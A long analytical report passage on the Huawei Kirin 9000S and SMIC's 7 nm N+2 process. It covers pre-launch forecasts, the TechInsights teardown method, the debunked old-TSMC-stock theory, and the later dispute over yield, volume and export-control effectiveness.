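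Even if SMIC had returned to its old sales breakdown, outsiders would have had at most an ambiguous hint of 7 nm production. According to DIGITIMES, SMIC had not reported FinFET sales separately since the second quarter of 2020. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* explained that SMIC had combined them with 28 nm sales. Growth in the combined figure could therefore have come from either.

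The remaining figures were far too coarse to reveal a small run of advanced chips. SMIC shipped the equivalent of 1.25 million 200 mm wafers in the first quarter of 2023 (SMIC, 2023). At a yield of 30 percent, a million processors the size of the Kirin 9000S would need about 12,600 of these 200 mm equivalents, or 1 percent of that quarter's shipments. Total shipments had fallen by 32 percent in a year and the factories were running at 68 percent of capacity, so the figures mostly reflected a slump in SMIC's business.

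SMIC also changed the standard company description at the end of its quarterly releases. In its second-quarter release in August 2022, SMIC (2022) still listed processes from "0.35 micron to 14 nanometer". In its third-quarter release on 10 November, SMIC (2022) changed this to "0.35 micron to FinFET", which was vaguer but more accurate, because N+1 and N+2 are FinFET processes too. SMIC also said in the November release that the US rules had an "adverse impact" on production, yet it raised its planned capital spending for 2022 from $5.0 billion to $6.6 billion. The increase could have been a sign of advanced production, but SMIC was also building four other factories at the time.

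In spring 2023 SMIC removed 14 nm from the list of services on its website, and observers interpreted this in opposite ways. Tom's Hardware asked in its headline whether US sanctions were the reason, and suggested that SMIC might no longer be able to make chips for customers on its latest processes. It also noted that two other pages on the site still advertised 14 nm, and that one of them offered regular test runs. Liang and Ke argued in the DIGITIMES article *Why are Huawei, SMIC taking different approaches against US curbs?* that SMIC had taken its FinFET development "underground". They noted that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun had spoken openly on the latest earnings call about SMIC's plans for mature chips, but had not mentioned 14 nm or 7 nm.

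The removal alone fit either reading. Chinese media reports in June, summarised in Liang and Lu's *SMIC subsidiary continues to fulfill Chinese demands for FinFET capabilities*, provided further evidence. The SMIC subsidiary that runs SN1 and SN2 was reportedly still offering processes at 14 nm and below, and was the largest buyer from Naura, a Chinese equipment maker whose orders had exceeded expectations. A company is unlikely to buy that much equipment for factories it is closing. According to the same reports, the subsidiary's "10 nm" process still had a low yield, and expanding it made little economic sense. This process may have been N+1, which some Chinese brokers had classed as 10 nm.

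### Forecasts of Huawei's return

Reports that Huawei would sell 5G phones again began around the time of the US rules. *Huawei reportedly looking to work around US sanctions with redesigned 5G phones* (Wooden, 2022) summarised a Financial Times story that such phones could arrive as soon as 2023, but the story did not forecast the Kirin 9000S. According to Total Telecom's *Huawei needs to bring 5G phones back to the market*, Huawei planned to rework existing models with less advanced Chinese chips in place of the Kirin processors, and the phones would probably be worse than its earlier 5G models.

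Reuters came much closer on 12 July 2023 with *China's Huawei poised to overcome US ban with return of 5G phones* (Kirton, 2023), which cited three research firms that had information from Huawei's suppliers and spoke anonymously. They expected Huawei to return to 5G by the end of the year with chips made by SMIC. One firm named the N+1 process and forecast a yield below 50 percent, which it thought would limit shipments to 2 to 4 million phones. Another had noticed that Huawei had asked SMIC to make components below 14 nm for 5G products that year. Doug Fuller, a chip industry researcher at Copenhagen Business School, told Reuters that the chips were "going to be costly" and that he did not see them as price competitive.

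Others mostly elaborated on this report. In *Is Huawei preparing a return to 5G smartphones?*, Mo quoted an analyst who expected 8 to 10 million phones at first but worried about yield and overheating. A few weeks before the launch, Amanda Liang wrote in *China's Huawei returning to 5G phone market with SMIC chips* that it was increasingly evident that SMIC could make 7 nm chips, but she feared it might be able to supply chips for only a few phone models, as a symbol.

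| Forecast | Expected chip | Expected timing | Expected 5G phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, October 2022 | less advanced Chinese chip, not a Kirin | as soon as 2023 | – |
| First firm in Kirton, July 2023 | SMIC N+1 | by the end of 2023 | 2–4 million |
| Second firm in Kirton, July 2023 | SMIC, below 14 nm | by the end of 2023 | up to 10 million |
| Analyst in Mo, July 2023 | SMIC N+1 | by the end of 2023 | 8–10 million at first |
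| Amanda Liang, August 2023 | SMIC 7 nm | 2023 or 2024 | possibly a symbolic number |

A yield below 50 percent does not by itself explain the lowest numerical forecast, which also depended on SMIC using only a small part of its capacity for Huawei. At about 600 processors to a wafer, making 4 million working ones takes about 13,000 wafers at a yield of 50 percent and 27,000 at 25 percent. SMIC's FinFET capacity had already reached 15,000 wafers a month by the end of 2020, so even at the lower yield this would take less than two months. According to CSIS, the Chinese broker Guolian Securities had reported in June 2020 that SMIC planned a much larger output of 35,000 wafers a month of 7 nm chips at SN2, though the report gave no date. At a yield of 50 percent, that would be enough for about 10 million processors a month.

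### Who was surprised, and by what

The evidence that US leaders were surprised comes from their reactions after the launch, and it is weaker than it looks. CSIS wrote that perhaps the most surprising fact about the breakthrough was that so many of them were "evidently surprised". One of its examples is Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who declined to comment until the government knew more about the chip. An official who had known about it for months from secret sources might have given the same answer. The other example is a letter in which Republican members of Congress said they were "extremely troubled and perplexed". They were perplexed by what the phone suggested about the effectiveness of the export controls, which is a separate question from whether SMIC could make such a chip.

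A 7 nm-class process from SMIC should not have surprised anyone who followed the industry, because TechInsights had announced one in July 2022. Some readers may have rejected the label because SMIC's N+1 process had the pitches of a 10 nm process, but even by that standard SMIC was well past 14 nm.

A complete phone processor was a bigger step than the mining chip. The July reports predicted one, but no outsider had a sample, and the mining chip hadn't shown that SMIC could make dense memory or get an acceptable yield on a large chip. Amanda Liang was also unsure whether Huawei would build the 5G modem into the processor or use a separate one, which would have drained the battery faster. The Kirin 9000S has a built-in modem. Huawei had already built a modem into a processor made on TSMC's 7 nm process in 2019, so what outsiders learned was mostly about SMIC.

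Even the best-informed forecasters got the process generation wrong. Reuters and Mo both named N+1, but the chip was N+2. Liang Mong Song had described N+2 as the faster process in 2020, and the letter under his name probably put its risk production in April 2021. Someone who took these statements seriously would have expected a better chip than the July forecasts implied. The chip's quality did surprise specialists. SemiAnalysis' *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* compared identical Arm cores and found that those in the Kirin 9000S roughly matched the speed and power use of those in a Qualcomm chip made on a Samsung 4 nm process. It concluded that N+2 was "better than most in the west realize".

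The phone went on sale seven weeks after the Reuters report, only slightly earlier than the report's sources had expected. They had expected 5G versions of existing phones in 2023 and new launches probably in early 2024. The phone was late, however, by SMIC's apparent schedule. TSMC took about 17 months to get from risk production of N7 to a phone in the shops, while SMIC took about 28 months with N+2 if the April 2021 date is right. Most of those 28 months had passed before the October 2022 rules, which makes it less surprising that the rules did not stop the chip.

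The volume surprised outsiders only in the following weeks, when Huawei revised its sales plans. According to CSIS, the revised plans implied that Huawei would sell about 20 million phones with the new chips in 2023. That was twice the highest July forecast and at least five times the lowest.

SMIC's willingness to make the chip may also have surprised outsiders. Since 2020, US rules had prohibited foundries that used American technology from making Huawei's chips without a licence, and SMIC had avoided open confrontation with Washington. Some outsiders may have believed SMIC could make a Kirin but would not risk the consequences.

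### Missing signs or discounted signs

There is no public evidence of what US intelligence agencies knew about N+2 or the Kirin 9000S before the launch, so it is unclear whether they failed to collect the relevant intelligence. The threat assessment's passages on mature chips do not settle the question, since the agencies do not publish everything they know. CSIS acknowledged that the agencies might have had more answers than the government was making public. It hoped that the information had merely failed to reach US leaders, but it had no evidence of this.

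By mid-July 2023, English-language sources had reported SMIC's process, its customer and the approximate date. CSIS wrote that the phone and its chip "were not well-kept secrets", and that Chinese executives were commenting publicly on the reports that month. Anyone who still thought SMIC was stuck at 14 nm had overlooked or discounted these reports.

Much of the doubt about SMIC's 7 nm chips came from treating a commercial argument as a technical one. Low yields and high costs were good reasons to think SMIC wouldn't make money from the chips, but they gave little reason to doubt that it would produce them. Fuller recognised this when he told Reuters that Huawei could go ahead if it wanted to "eat the cost". The assumption that SMIC's factories would decline without American servicing probably added to the doubt, since it made SMIC's silence look like retreat.

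Some of the scepticism was reasonable. The July forecasts came from anonymous firms that disagreed about volume by up to a factor of five. The only 7 nm SMIC chip outsiders had examined was small, and Huawei had announced in March 2023 that its new design software worked only for chips at 14 nm and above. In early August, a careful analyst could have thought a Huawei phone with a 7 nm chip was likely that year and still expected it to be a token product.

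Outsiders lacked evidence of N+2's yield, volume and quality. SMIC published no figures from which they could have calculated output, and they knew of no N+2 chip on sale that a laboratory could measure. A year before the phone appeared, closer attention to the public record could have corrected the belief that SMIC was limited to 14 nm, but it would not have shown how dense N+2 was or whether it could produce working memory.

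## August and September 2023: how the laboratory identified the Kirin 9000S

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale around noon on 29 August 2023, without advertising and two weeks before its planned launch event. Its online shop listed the price as 6,999 yuan but did not name the processor or the network standard, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei surprises with presales of its latest Mate handset*. Staff at the flagship store in Shenzhen, the only physical shop selling the phone that day, would not tell the newspaper whether the phone was 4G or 5G. One salesperson said, "I can only say it's very fast," and suggested that customers test the connection themselves.

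Buyers soon posted speed tests and teardown videos. One Chinese blogger recorded a peak of 856 megabits per second, almost three times the 4G limit CMGM gave. The best 4G networks can exceed that limit, so the test was good but not conclusive evidence of 5G. TechInsights' radio engineers later confirmed 5G with their own test, reported in *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro ALN-AL00 Smartphone*.

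The benchmark app AnTuTu identified the processor as the Kirin 9000S, as TechNode's *Huawei springs surprise with early sales of Mate 60 Pro* (2023) reported the next day. The app listed twelve cores, but the chip has eight. AnTuTu probably counted the four larger ones twice because each can run two threads at once.

None of these tests reliably showed how the chip was manufactured. In AnTuTu's test the processor beat Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888, which Samsung had made on a 5 nm process, and users shared screenshots that listed the Kirin 9000S as a 5 nm chip. An app cannot measure transistors, but it could have looked up the chip's part number in a table. The Kirin 9000S has the same part number, Hi36A0, as the older Kirin 9000, which TSMC made on its 5 nm process, so such a lookup could easily have returned "5 nm". Technical experts already widely believed that the process was SMIC's N+2,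 according to TrendForce's *Huawei Mate 60's Kirin 9000s* (2023), published on 30 August.

TrendForce's *Huawei’s Mate 60 Pro Impresses Market, SoC Competition Key Against Qualcomm/MediaTek* (2023) noted that results for a Huawei device, probably the Mate 60 Pro, had been appearing in the public database of Geekbench, another benchmark, since 30 March. Anyone watching the database could have learned that Huawei was testing a fast new phone five months before the phone went on sale, but not who had made its processor.

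By 1 September teardown firms around the world were racing to get a phone, according to a Reuters story in TechCentral. Dan Hutcheson, TechInsights' vice chair, told Reuters that the processor appeared to use advanced technology from SMIC, but he was still unsure of the node. Hutcheson later recalled in *Huawei Strikes Back* that a phone reached the Ottawa laboratory less than a week after sales began. When it arrived, TechInsights announced that it would test whether the processor was N+2, and said two findings would make the chip a milestone: on-chip SRAM and a 5G radio chipset.

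The first analysis took about a day. Bloomberg News commissioned the teardown and published the result on 4 September, in a story excerpted in OODA Loop's *Huawei Teardown Shows Chip Breakthrough in Blow to US Sanctions* (2023). Reuters received the report the same day, and TechInsights published its own post on 5 September. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* called the finding weekend news, so the laboratory probably did the work on 2 and 3 September. The identification therefore came about five days after the first sale, and the phone was in transit to Canada for most of that time.

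TechInsights' later reports give 3 September as the launch date. Full-scale sales began that day at 18:08, according to TechNode's *Huawei saw a sellout launch of Mate 60 Pro model on September 3* (2023), but counting from then makes it seem that the laboratory needed almost no time to identify the chip.

### Taking the chip apart

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*, the laboratory's main report on the chip, includes images from each stage of the work. The stages usually run in the following order, with rough times for a well-equipped laboratory.

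1. Engineers X-ray the package, which takes minutes for a flat image and a few hours for a three-dimensional scan, and does no damage. Chinese state media had reported that the chip used "stacking", and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions* wondered whether Huawei had put the modem on top of the processor. The research firm Yole made its own teardown, and Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes a processor die with a separate memory package on top, a normal arrangement in phones.

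2. They read the markings, take off the memory and strip away the epoxy around the die (the piece of silicon itself). This takes an hour or two. The part is marked Hi36A0 GFCV120, while the Kirin 9000 from 2020 is marked Hi36A0 GFCV101. The new suffix suggests a new version of the chip, but markings are weak evidence because the manufacturer can print whatever it likes.

3. They measure the die and photograph it, first from above and then again after removing the wiring down to the gates. The photographs take hours to a few days, depending on how many layers have to come off. They show the floorplan, meaning where each core and memory block sits. TechInsights found a different floorplan from the Kirin 9000's, with Huawei's own processor and graphics cores.

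4. They polish part of the die at a very shallow angle. The resulting bevel cuts through the layers gradually, so a single view from above shows one wiring layer after another. TechInsights made bevels through both logic and SRAM. This takes up to a day.

5. They cut two slices at right angles to each other, each less than about 100 nm thick, and image them in a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the slice. The cut across the fins shows the fin pitch and the height of the standard cells, and the cut across the gates shows the gate pitch. A first pair of slices takes most of a working day. This step determines the process class.

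6. They identify the materials from the X-rays that each element emits under the electron beam, or from the energy the electrons lose on their way through. This adds a few hours per slice. It can also prevent mistakes: when Ahmad and Wagner examined SMIC's later N+3 process, they took an odd pattern of fins for an unusual kind of logic until this analysis showed that they had cut through SRAM.

The die area attracted the most attention, but the floorplan is much better evidence that the Kirin 9000S and the Kirin 9000 are different chips. TechInsights measured the 9000S at 107 square millimetres, 2 percent more than the 9000's 105. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* lists the chip's dimensions as 10.50 × 10.23 mm inside its protective border and 10.66 × 10.39 mm to the outer edge, which works out to 107.4 and 110.8 square millimetres.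 These two areas differ by more than the two processors do, so the comparison is valid only if TechInsights measured both chips the same way, as it presumably did.

The photographs and a first pair of slices would have been enough for TechInsights to make its announcement without completing all six steps. Both can be done in a day.

### From dimensions to a process class

TechInsights described two rounds of measurements. In the first, it found features finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than any it had seen in 5 nm chips, which left 10 nm and 7 nm as the possible classes. In the second, it measured the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the pitches of the lower metal layers, and concluded that the chip had 7 nm features. It published this conclusion but made the measurements available only to subscribers.

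Most of the numbers became public in June 2026, when Ahmad and Wagner compared N+3 with N+2. They gave N+2's standard-cell height as 252 nm, and the other dimensions can be calculated from the percentage shrinks they reported. For example, N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm, which they called a 9.5 percent shrink, so N+2's was 57 ÷ 0.905, or about 63 nm. The table compares the results with the TSMC processes from the first section.

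| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | TSMC 16 nm | TSMC N7 | TSMC N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm (derived) | 90 nm | 57 nm | 51 nm |
| Smallest metal pitch | about 40 nm (derived) | 64 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| Standard-cell height (densest cells) | 252 nm (stated) | – | 240 nm | 210 nm |
| SRAM bitcell area (densest cells) | about 0.032 µm² (derived from an estimate) | 0.074 µm² | 0.027 µm² | 0.021 µm² |
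| Logic density (million transistors per mm²) | about 93 (derived) | – | 91 | 138 |

The derived values are consistent with other information about the process. Ahmad and Wagner's percentages give a pitch of about 42 nm for both the first and second wiring layers above the local one. TechInsights reported that the cells are six wires high, which gives a cell height of 252 nm. Ahmad and Wagner also wrote that N+2 has three first-layer wires for every two gates, which matches a gate pitch of 63 nm. They had not taken apart the most recent N+2 phone processor, the Kirin 9020, so their N+2 figures may come from other laboratories, including TechInsights. The agreement therefore checks the arithmetic but is not a second measurement.

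These figures should also hold for the Kirin 9000S, although they appeared three years later. Wccftech's *Huawei Kirin 9020 continues to use SMIC 7nm process* reports that TechInsights found the same minimum features and critical dimensions in the Kirin 9020 as in the 9000S.

The 14 nm class is easy to exclude. Its tightest gate pitch is Intel's, at 70 nm, so a laboratory would have to be wrong by 7 nm to confuse it with a 63 nm pitch. Microscopists can reduce their error by measuring across many gates and dividing by the number of pitches. Twenty pitches would span 1,260 nm in one case and 1,400 nm in the other, and an error of 10 nm over the whole distance would change the calculated pitch by only 0.5 nm.

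Minatake Mitchell Kashio, head of the Tokyo firm Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, nevertheless called the Kirin 9000S a 14 nm chip. Gizmochina reported that he based this on Fomalhaut's own analysis of handset teardowns. A teardown identifies a handset's components, but special techniques that make a 14 nm chip faster would not move its gates closer together.

The smallest metal pitch rules out the 5 nm class. It is more than 40 percent larger in N+2 (40 nm) than in N5 (28 nm), while the gate pitches differ by only 24 percent. But a laboratory has to measure the metal pitch where the wires are packed tightly. Ahmad and Wagner measured about 43 nm in a layer of TSMC's N6 process with a nominal pitch of 40 nm, and attributed the difference to sparse wiring at that spot.

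It is harder to tell whether N+2 is a 7 nm or a 10 nm process, as it had been with N+1. Multiplying the gate pitch by the second-layer wire pitch gives about 2,650 square nanometres for N+2, compared with 2,280 for N7 and, by the estimate from Jones's density figure, roughly 2,760 for both N+1 and TSMC's 10 nm process. Jones had expected SMIC's next step to tighten its pitches to those of N7, but N+2 went only about a quarter of the way, so on this measure it is still closer to 10 nm.

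The density supports the 7 nm label. N+2 has single breaks between its cells, as N+1 does, so the usual formula gives:

- small gate: 4 ÷ (3 × 63 nm × 252 nm) = 84 million transistors per mm²
- flip-flop: 32 ÷ (19 × 63 nm × 252 nm) = 106 million transistors per mm²
- weighted 60 to 40: 93 million transistors per mm²

The same calculation for N+3 gives 113.4 million, the figure Ahmad and Wagner published, so they evidently count the same way. At 93 million, N+2 is slightly denser than N7 and a third less dense than N5. It is only about 4 percent denser than N+1, which fits what Liang Mong Song told analysts in February 2020.

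The density also helps explain the new floorplan. If Huawei had moved the Kirin 9000 to N+2 unchanged, and everything on it had scaled in proportion to the logic, the die would have grown from 105 to about 155 square millimetres. Huawei kept the new die to 107 by putting less on it. For instance, the Kirin 9000 had two large cores and one small one for neural networks, while the processors on N+2 have one of each. Ahmad and Wagner thought Huawei probably dropped the second large core to save area.

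### Why SMIC, and why N+2

Dimensions alone do not identify a chip's manufacturer. TechInsights attributed the chip to SMIC because of "various identifying features on the die", which Hutcheson called the fingerprints of SMIC's manufacturing process. Neither publicly specified the features. Foundries differ in features such as the protective border around a die, the marks for aligning masks and the exact shapes of fins and contacts, which a laboratory recognises by comparing them with earlier chips. TechInsights had already examined SMIC's 14 nm process and the N+1 mining chip. Without those earlier examinations, it could still have identified the class of process, but it would have had much less evidence of who made the chip.

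The published figures partly rule out the possibility that the Kirin 9000S was an old TSMC chip. TSMC's closest process to N+2 is N7+, a variant of its 7 nm process that prints some layers with EUV. N7+ also has single breaks between cells and three first-layer wires for every two gates, and Huawei was its only customer, so it would be the most plausible TSMC source. But TSMC announced that N7+ was 15 to 20 percent denser than N7, or about 105 to 109 million transistors per square millimetre, well above the 93 million of N+2.

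TechInsights applied the label "N+2" to the process. Huawei and SMIC did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about the chip, and a die is not marked with the name of its process. Hutcheson explained that TechInsights chose the label because the cells were shorter and smaller than in N+1. The inference is reasonable, since SMIC had announced only one successor to N+1, but it is less certain than the identification of the manufacturer or the 7 nm class.

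Other firms added less independent support than their number suggests. Yole confirmed that the chip was made differently from the Kirin 9000, but wrote that it had "assumed" the process was SMIC's N+2. Counterpoint Research (2024) published a 25-page analysis in April 2024 with X-rays, cross-sections and a die photograph, but described its conclusions about the process and the manufacturer as speculation. The public evidence that SMIC made the chip therefore depended heavily on one laboratory and its collection of reference chips.

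### What the slower reports added

TechInsights numbered its main report ACE-2309-801 and its floorplan report DFR-2309-801, so both probably date from September 2023. It also sold two specialised analyses, whose public summaries are undated. Yole's study came out around the turn of the year.

One of them covers the behaviour of individual transistors. TechInsights exposed the contacts of single transistors in one of the processor cores, touched them with very fine probes and recorded how much current flowed at each voltage. It did this for both types of transistor, NMOS and PMOS. These measurements show how strongly a transistor switches on and how much current it leaks when off. Neither can be determined from the transistor's pitch, so two processes with the same dimensions can still differ in speed and battery life.

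The other specialised analysis reconstructs the manufacturing process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* lists the hundreds of steps needed to make the chip. A fuller version, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow (Full) Analysis*, adds a three-dimensional emulation, in which software simulates the steps and builds a model of the structure they would produce. Engineers can compare this model with cross-sections of the real chip. A good match makes the reconstruction plausible but does not prove that SMIC used the same steps, because different sequences can produce the same structure.

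The memory was the most important new evidence of what SMIC could manufacture. The mining chip had contained almost no SRAM. TechInsights now described N+2 as the first Chinese process of its kind without EUV in which it had found everything a complete processor needs, including memory bitcells and passive elements such as capacitors and resistors.

Dense memory is a demanding test of a manufacturing process because it needs millions of cells with closely matched transistors. An SRAM cell stores a bit in two small circuits that keep each other in a fixed state, and if their transistors are too unequal, the cell can lose the bit when the processor reads it. The Kirin 9020, made on the same process, has 10 megabytes of cache shared by its larger cores and 8 megabytes for the chip as a whole, or about 150 million cells. If one cell in a million failed, the chip would have 150 bad ones. Spare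 rows can replace only a limited number of faulty cells, so SMIC had to keep its smallest transistors nearly identical across the whole die.

N+2's memory was not as good as its logic. Ahmad and Wagner found that its bitcells were unusually large for the 7 nm class. They estimated that the densest cell in N+3 measures 0.026 square micrometres, about 19 percent smaller than in N+2. The N+2 cell would therefore be roughly 0.032 square micrometres, nearly a fifth larger than in N7. SMIC may have enlarged the cells to make them more reliable.

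The memory's density is another argument against a 14 nm process, and it doesn't require a cross-section of the chip. Ahmad and Wagner measured a 128-kilobyte block of cache in a die photograph of the Kirin 9020 at 0.0477 square millimetres, or 0.045 square micrometres per bit, including the circuits that read and write the cells. In TSMC's 16 nm process, the cell alone takes 0.074 square micrometres.

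The phone processor was also stronger evidence than the mining chip because its circuits were more varied. The Kirin 9000S included a 5G modem that SemiAnalysis judged to be on par with Qualcomm's best. The separate radio chips between the modem and the antennas were also Chinese. SemiAnalysis considered this the most important point, since many had thought China could not make such chips. The radio chips are evidence about China's chip industry in general, but not about N+2.

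### The theory of old TSMC stock

Some people doubted that SMIC had made the chip. Huawei had stockpiled processors before TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020, and early commenters on the Tom's Hardware article suggested that the Mate 60 Pro contained leftover chips. The theory spread in mid-October when, according to Gizmochina's *Kirin 9000s 5nm Kirin 9000 chip made by TSMC 3 years ago* (2023), a tipster on X, RGcloudS, wrote that the Kirin 9000S was the Kirin 9000 from 2020.

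RGcloudS's main evidence was a teardown photograph showing the code 2035 on the chip, which by the usual convention means the 35th week of 2020, or 24 to 30 August. The tipster also had a screenshot that listed the chip as 5 nm, and argued that SMIC could not make 7 nm chips in quantity with DUV machines. According to PhoneArena's *Tipster says 7nm Kirin 9000s made by SMIC is really 5nm Kirin*, RGcloudS calculated that Huawei could have stored 142 million of the older chips in three months.

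The stockpile is implausibly large. At about 600 dies per wafer, 142 million chips would require about 237,000 wafers even if every chip worked, or almost 80,000 a month. TSMC had begun volume production of N5 only that spring, and Apple was also using it.

TechInsights' measurements had already refuted the main claim, that the 9000S was a relabelled Kirin 9000, six weeks before it spread. A relabelled Kirin 9000 would have the dimensions of N5, including a smallest metal pitch of 28 nm, but the laboratory had found larger features than in any 5 nm chip. The two chips also have different floorplans and cores, which relabelling cannot change. Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Did Huawei just fool the world?* (2023) listed the visible differences a day after Gizmochina's article: the Kirin 9000 has standard Arm cores running at up to 3.13 GHz and a 24-core Arm graphics processor, while the 9000S has custom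 larger cores running at up to 2.62 GHz and Huawei's own four-core graphics processor.

These objections do not rule out another version of the theory, that TSMC made the 9000S in 2020 as an unknown design on one of its 7 nm processes. One of the Tom's Hardware commenters gave a good reason to reject this too. The four small cores in the 9000S are Arm's A510, which Arm launched in 2021. Chip designers can get a new core before its public launch, but they are unlikely to have had this one in mass production by September 2020. Hutcheson also described the die as newly manufactured, but did not explain how the team could tell.

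It remains unclear why the chip was marked 2035. The code is supposed to give the packaging date, but it is only printed on the outside, and a measurement of the transistors is stronger evidence. The code doesn't identify the foundry either. The Kirin 9006C, a processor in a later Huawei laptop, is marked 2035-CN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reported that this chip had the same process and wiring layers as the Kirin 9000, and concluded with high confidence that TSMC had made it. Huawei therefore still had TSMC processors from 2020, and TechInsights could tell them apart from SMIC's.

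## September 2023 onward: the dispute over yield, volume and equipment

After the teardown, the dispute was over how many of these chips SMIC could make. On 19 September 2023, three weeks after the phone went on sale, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House committee that the government had no evidence China could make 7 nm chips "at scale", as Shepardson reported in *US has no evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes* (2023). She said the phone had upset her and the lack of evidence was the only good news she could offer, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’* (2023).

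Raimondo did not define "at scale". She could have meant enough chips for one expensive phone model, for tens of millions of phones a year, or for a large supply of AI chips, which would require very different amounts of manufacturing capacity. A lack of evidence for mass production is also weaker than evidence against it.

### The competing readings

Republicans in Congress thought the chip proved the export controls had failed, regardless of how many SMIC could make. On 14 September, ten House Republicans wrote to Alan Estevez, the official in charge of the controls, asking for full blocking sanctions on Huawei and SMIC, the end of all existing export licences, and criminal charges against executives. Marco Rubio, then a senator, wrote to Raimondo the same day. Rubio (2023) was unsure whether the phone was a real breakthrough or whether the companies had relied on "older, uneconomical processes"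 or on stockpiled or smuggled foreign chips. Either way, he blamed the Commerce Department for letting American firms keep selling Huawei less advanced chips.

Yield mattered more to analysts who wanted to know whether the controls were slowing SMIC, and CSIS published two conflicting answers that autumn. In one, Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch expected production to stay small. They argued that DUV machines print imperfectly at these dimensions, so the yield could be as low as 15 percent. Repeated exposures also tie up the machines and raise energy and maintenance costs. They concluded that phones with the new chip might be only a small fraction of Huawei's sales. They also wrote that Raimondo's statement had confirmed experts' suspicions, which overstates what she said.

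Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, called the chip "a legitimate breakthrough". Industry sources had told him that the yield was roughly 50 percent and that SMIC was running 35,000 FinFET wafers a month at its two advanced Shanghai factories, about a third of them at 7 nm. At his estimate of 550 processors per wafer, that is about 3.2 million working processors a month, or 38 million a year.

SemiAnalysis was the most confident that SMIC could produce in volume. It called claims of a 10 percent yield "nonsense" and described N+2 as a real high-volume process. Its sources in China put the defect density at about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly double that of TSMC's mature processes. In DIGITIMES, Amanda Liang preferred "breakout" to "breakthrough". She cited Burn Lin, the former TSMC research executive who invented immersion lithography, the form of DUV printing SMIC used. Lin thought that the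 technique could reach 5 nm at most and that an acceptable yield would be very hard to achieve.

Kirk Yang, a technology analyst quoted in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone* (Lim, 2023), thought Huawei was probably losing money on every chip. Allen's figures suggest that cost was not much of an obstacle. He assumed that SMIC charged $10,000 per wafer, the price Apple had paid TSMC for 7 nm wafers. At that price, a working processor costs about $36 at a yield of 50 percent and $121 at 15 percent. By one estimate, Apple was paying TSMC $110 for a 4 nm processor. SMIC's wafers probably cost more than TSMC's because SMIC had less experience and scarcer equipment, but Huawei could have absorbed the cost of even a poor yield in a phone that sold for 6,999 yuan.

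The Commerce Department stuck to its position. Late in 2023, Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler told a House panel that the chip's performance and yield might not match the market for the phone, according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. She added that the chip performed worse than what Huawei had years earlier, and took this as a sign that the controls were working. Her comparison, presumably with the TSMC-made Kirin 9000, is a fair measure of what Huawei lost when it was cut off from TSMC, but not of how many chips SMIC could make.

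### Looking for yield in a working chip

A teardown could not settle the question of yield, because laboratories only get chips that have passed the factory's tests, so SemiAnalysis looked for indirect signs of a good yield. It noted that the fins, gates, contacts and lower wires looked clean and uniform in TechInsights' published images, and that the processor performed much the same from one phone to the next in tests posted on Chinese forums.

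The second sign is that the Kirin 9000S varied little from chip to chip. A chip can fail because a defect breaks a circuit, or because its transistors all work but are too slow or use too much power. If too many chips fail for speed or power, the manufacturer can relax the limits, but customers then receive chips that vary more. SemiAnalysis thought this had happened with a Qualcomm processor that Samsung made on a 4 nm process with poor yields. Phones with that processor differed by more than 10 percent. Huawei had probably not relaxed its limits for the Kirin 9000S.

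Neither sign is strong evidence about defects. Even at a yield of 15 percent, a chip the size of the Kirin would have about one fatal defect per 56 square millimetres. A microscope image of a few square micrometres would almost never show one, even in a chip picked at random before testing. Small differences between phones could also mean that Huawei rejected many chips under strict standards. SemiAnalysis conceded that its evidence was not "bullet proof" and that the share of chips failing for speed or power was unknown.

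### Yield on small and large chips

Because yield depends on chip size, the estimates are easier to compare as defect densities. With fatal defects falling at random, the share of chips that have none is:

yield = exp(−defect density × area)

The Kirin 9000S has an area of 1.07 square centimetres. Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, has an area of 6.66 square centimetres, according to Allen's March 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A yield of 50 percent on the phone chip implies 0.65 defects per square centimetre, since exp(−0.65 × 1.07) is about 0.5. At the same defect density, the AI chip's yield would be exp(−0.65 × 6.66), or about 1 percent.

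| Defects per cm² | Phone chip, 107 mm² | AI chip, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (SemiAnalysis' sources, 2023) | 86% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 81% | 26% |
| 0.24 | 77% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 50% | 1% |
| 1.77 | 15% | under 0.001% |

A process can therefore be good enough for phone chips but nearly useless for large AI chips. Two people who accept the same defect density could disagree about whether SMIC can produce chips "at scale" if one means phone chips and the other means AI chips.

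These figures do not account for defective chips that can still be used. AI chips contain many copies of the same circuits, so a manufacturer can include spares or switch off faulty copies and sell the chip as a slower model. Designers can also split a large chip into smaller ones and join the working pieces in one package. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes this approach as a way for Chinese firms to reach reasonable yields. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, cutting the 665 mm² chip in half would raise the yield from 20 percent for the whole chip to 45 percent for each half.

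By 2025, published estimates of the AI chip's yield differed by a factor of two. Allen reported about 20 percent, or 16 fully working chips out of roughly 80 on a wafer. The Financial Times reported about 40 percent in February 2025, citing two anonymous people. Allen's sources rejected this figure, and he suggested that it might include chips that worked only at reduced performance, in which case both figures could be correct for the same wafers.

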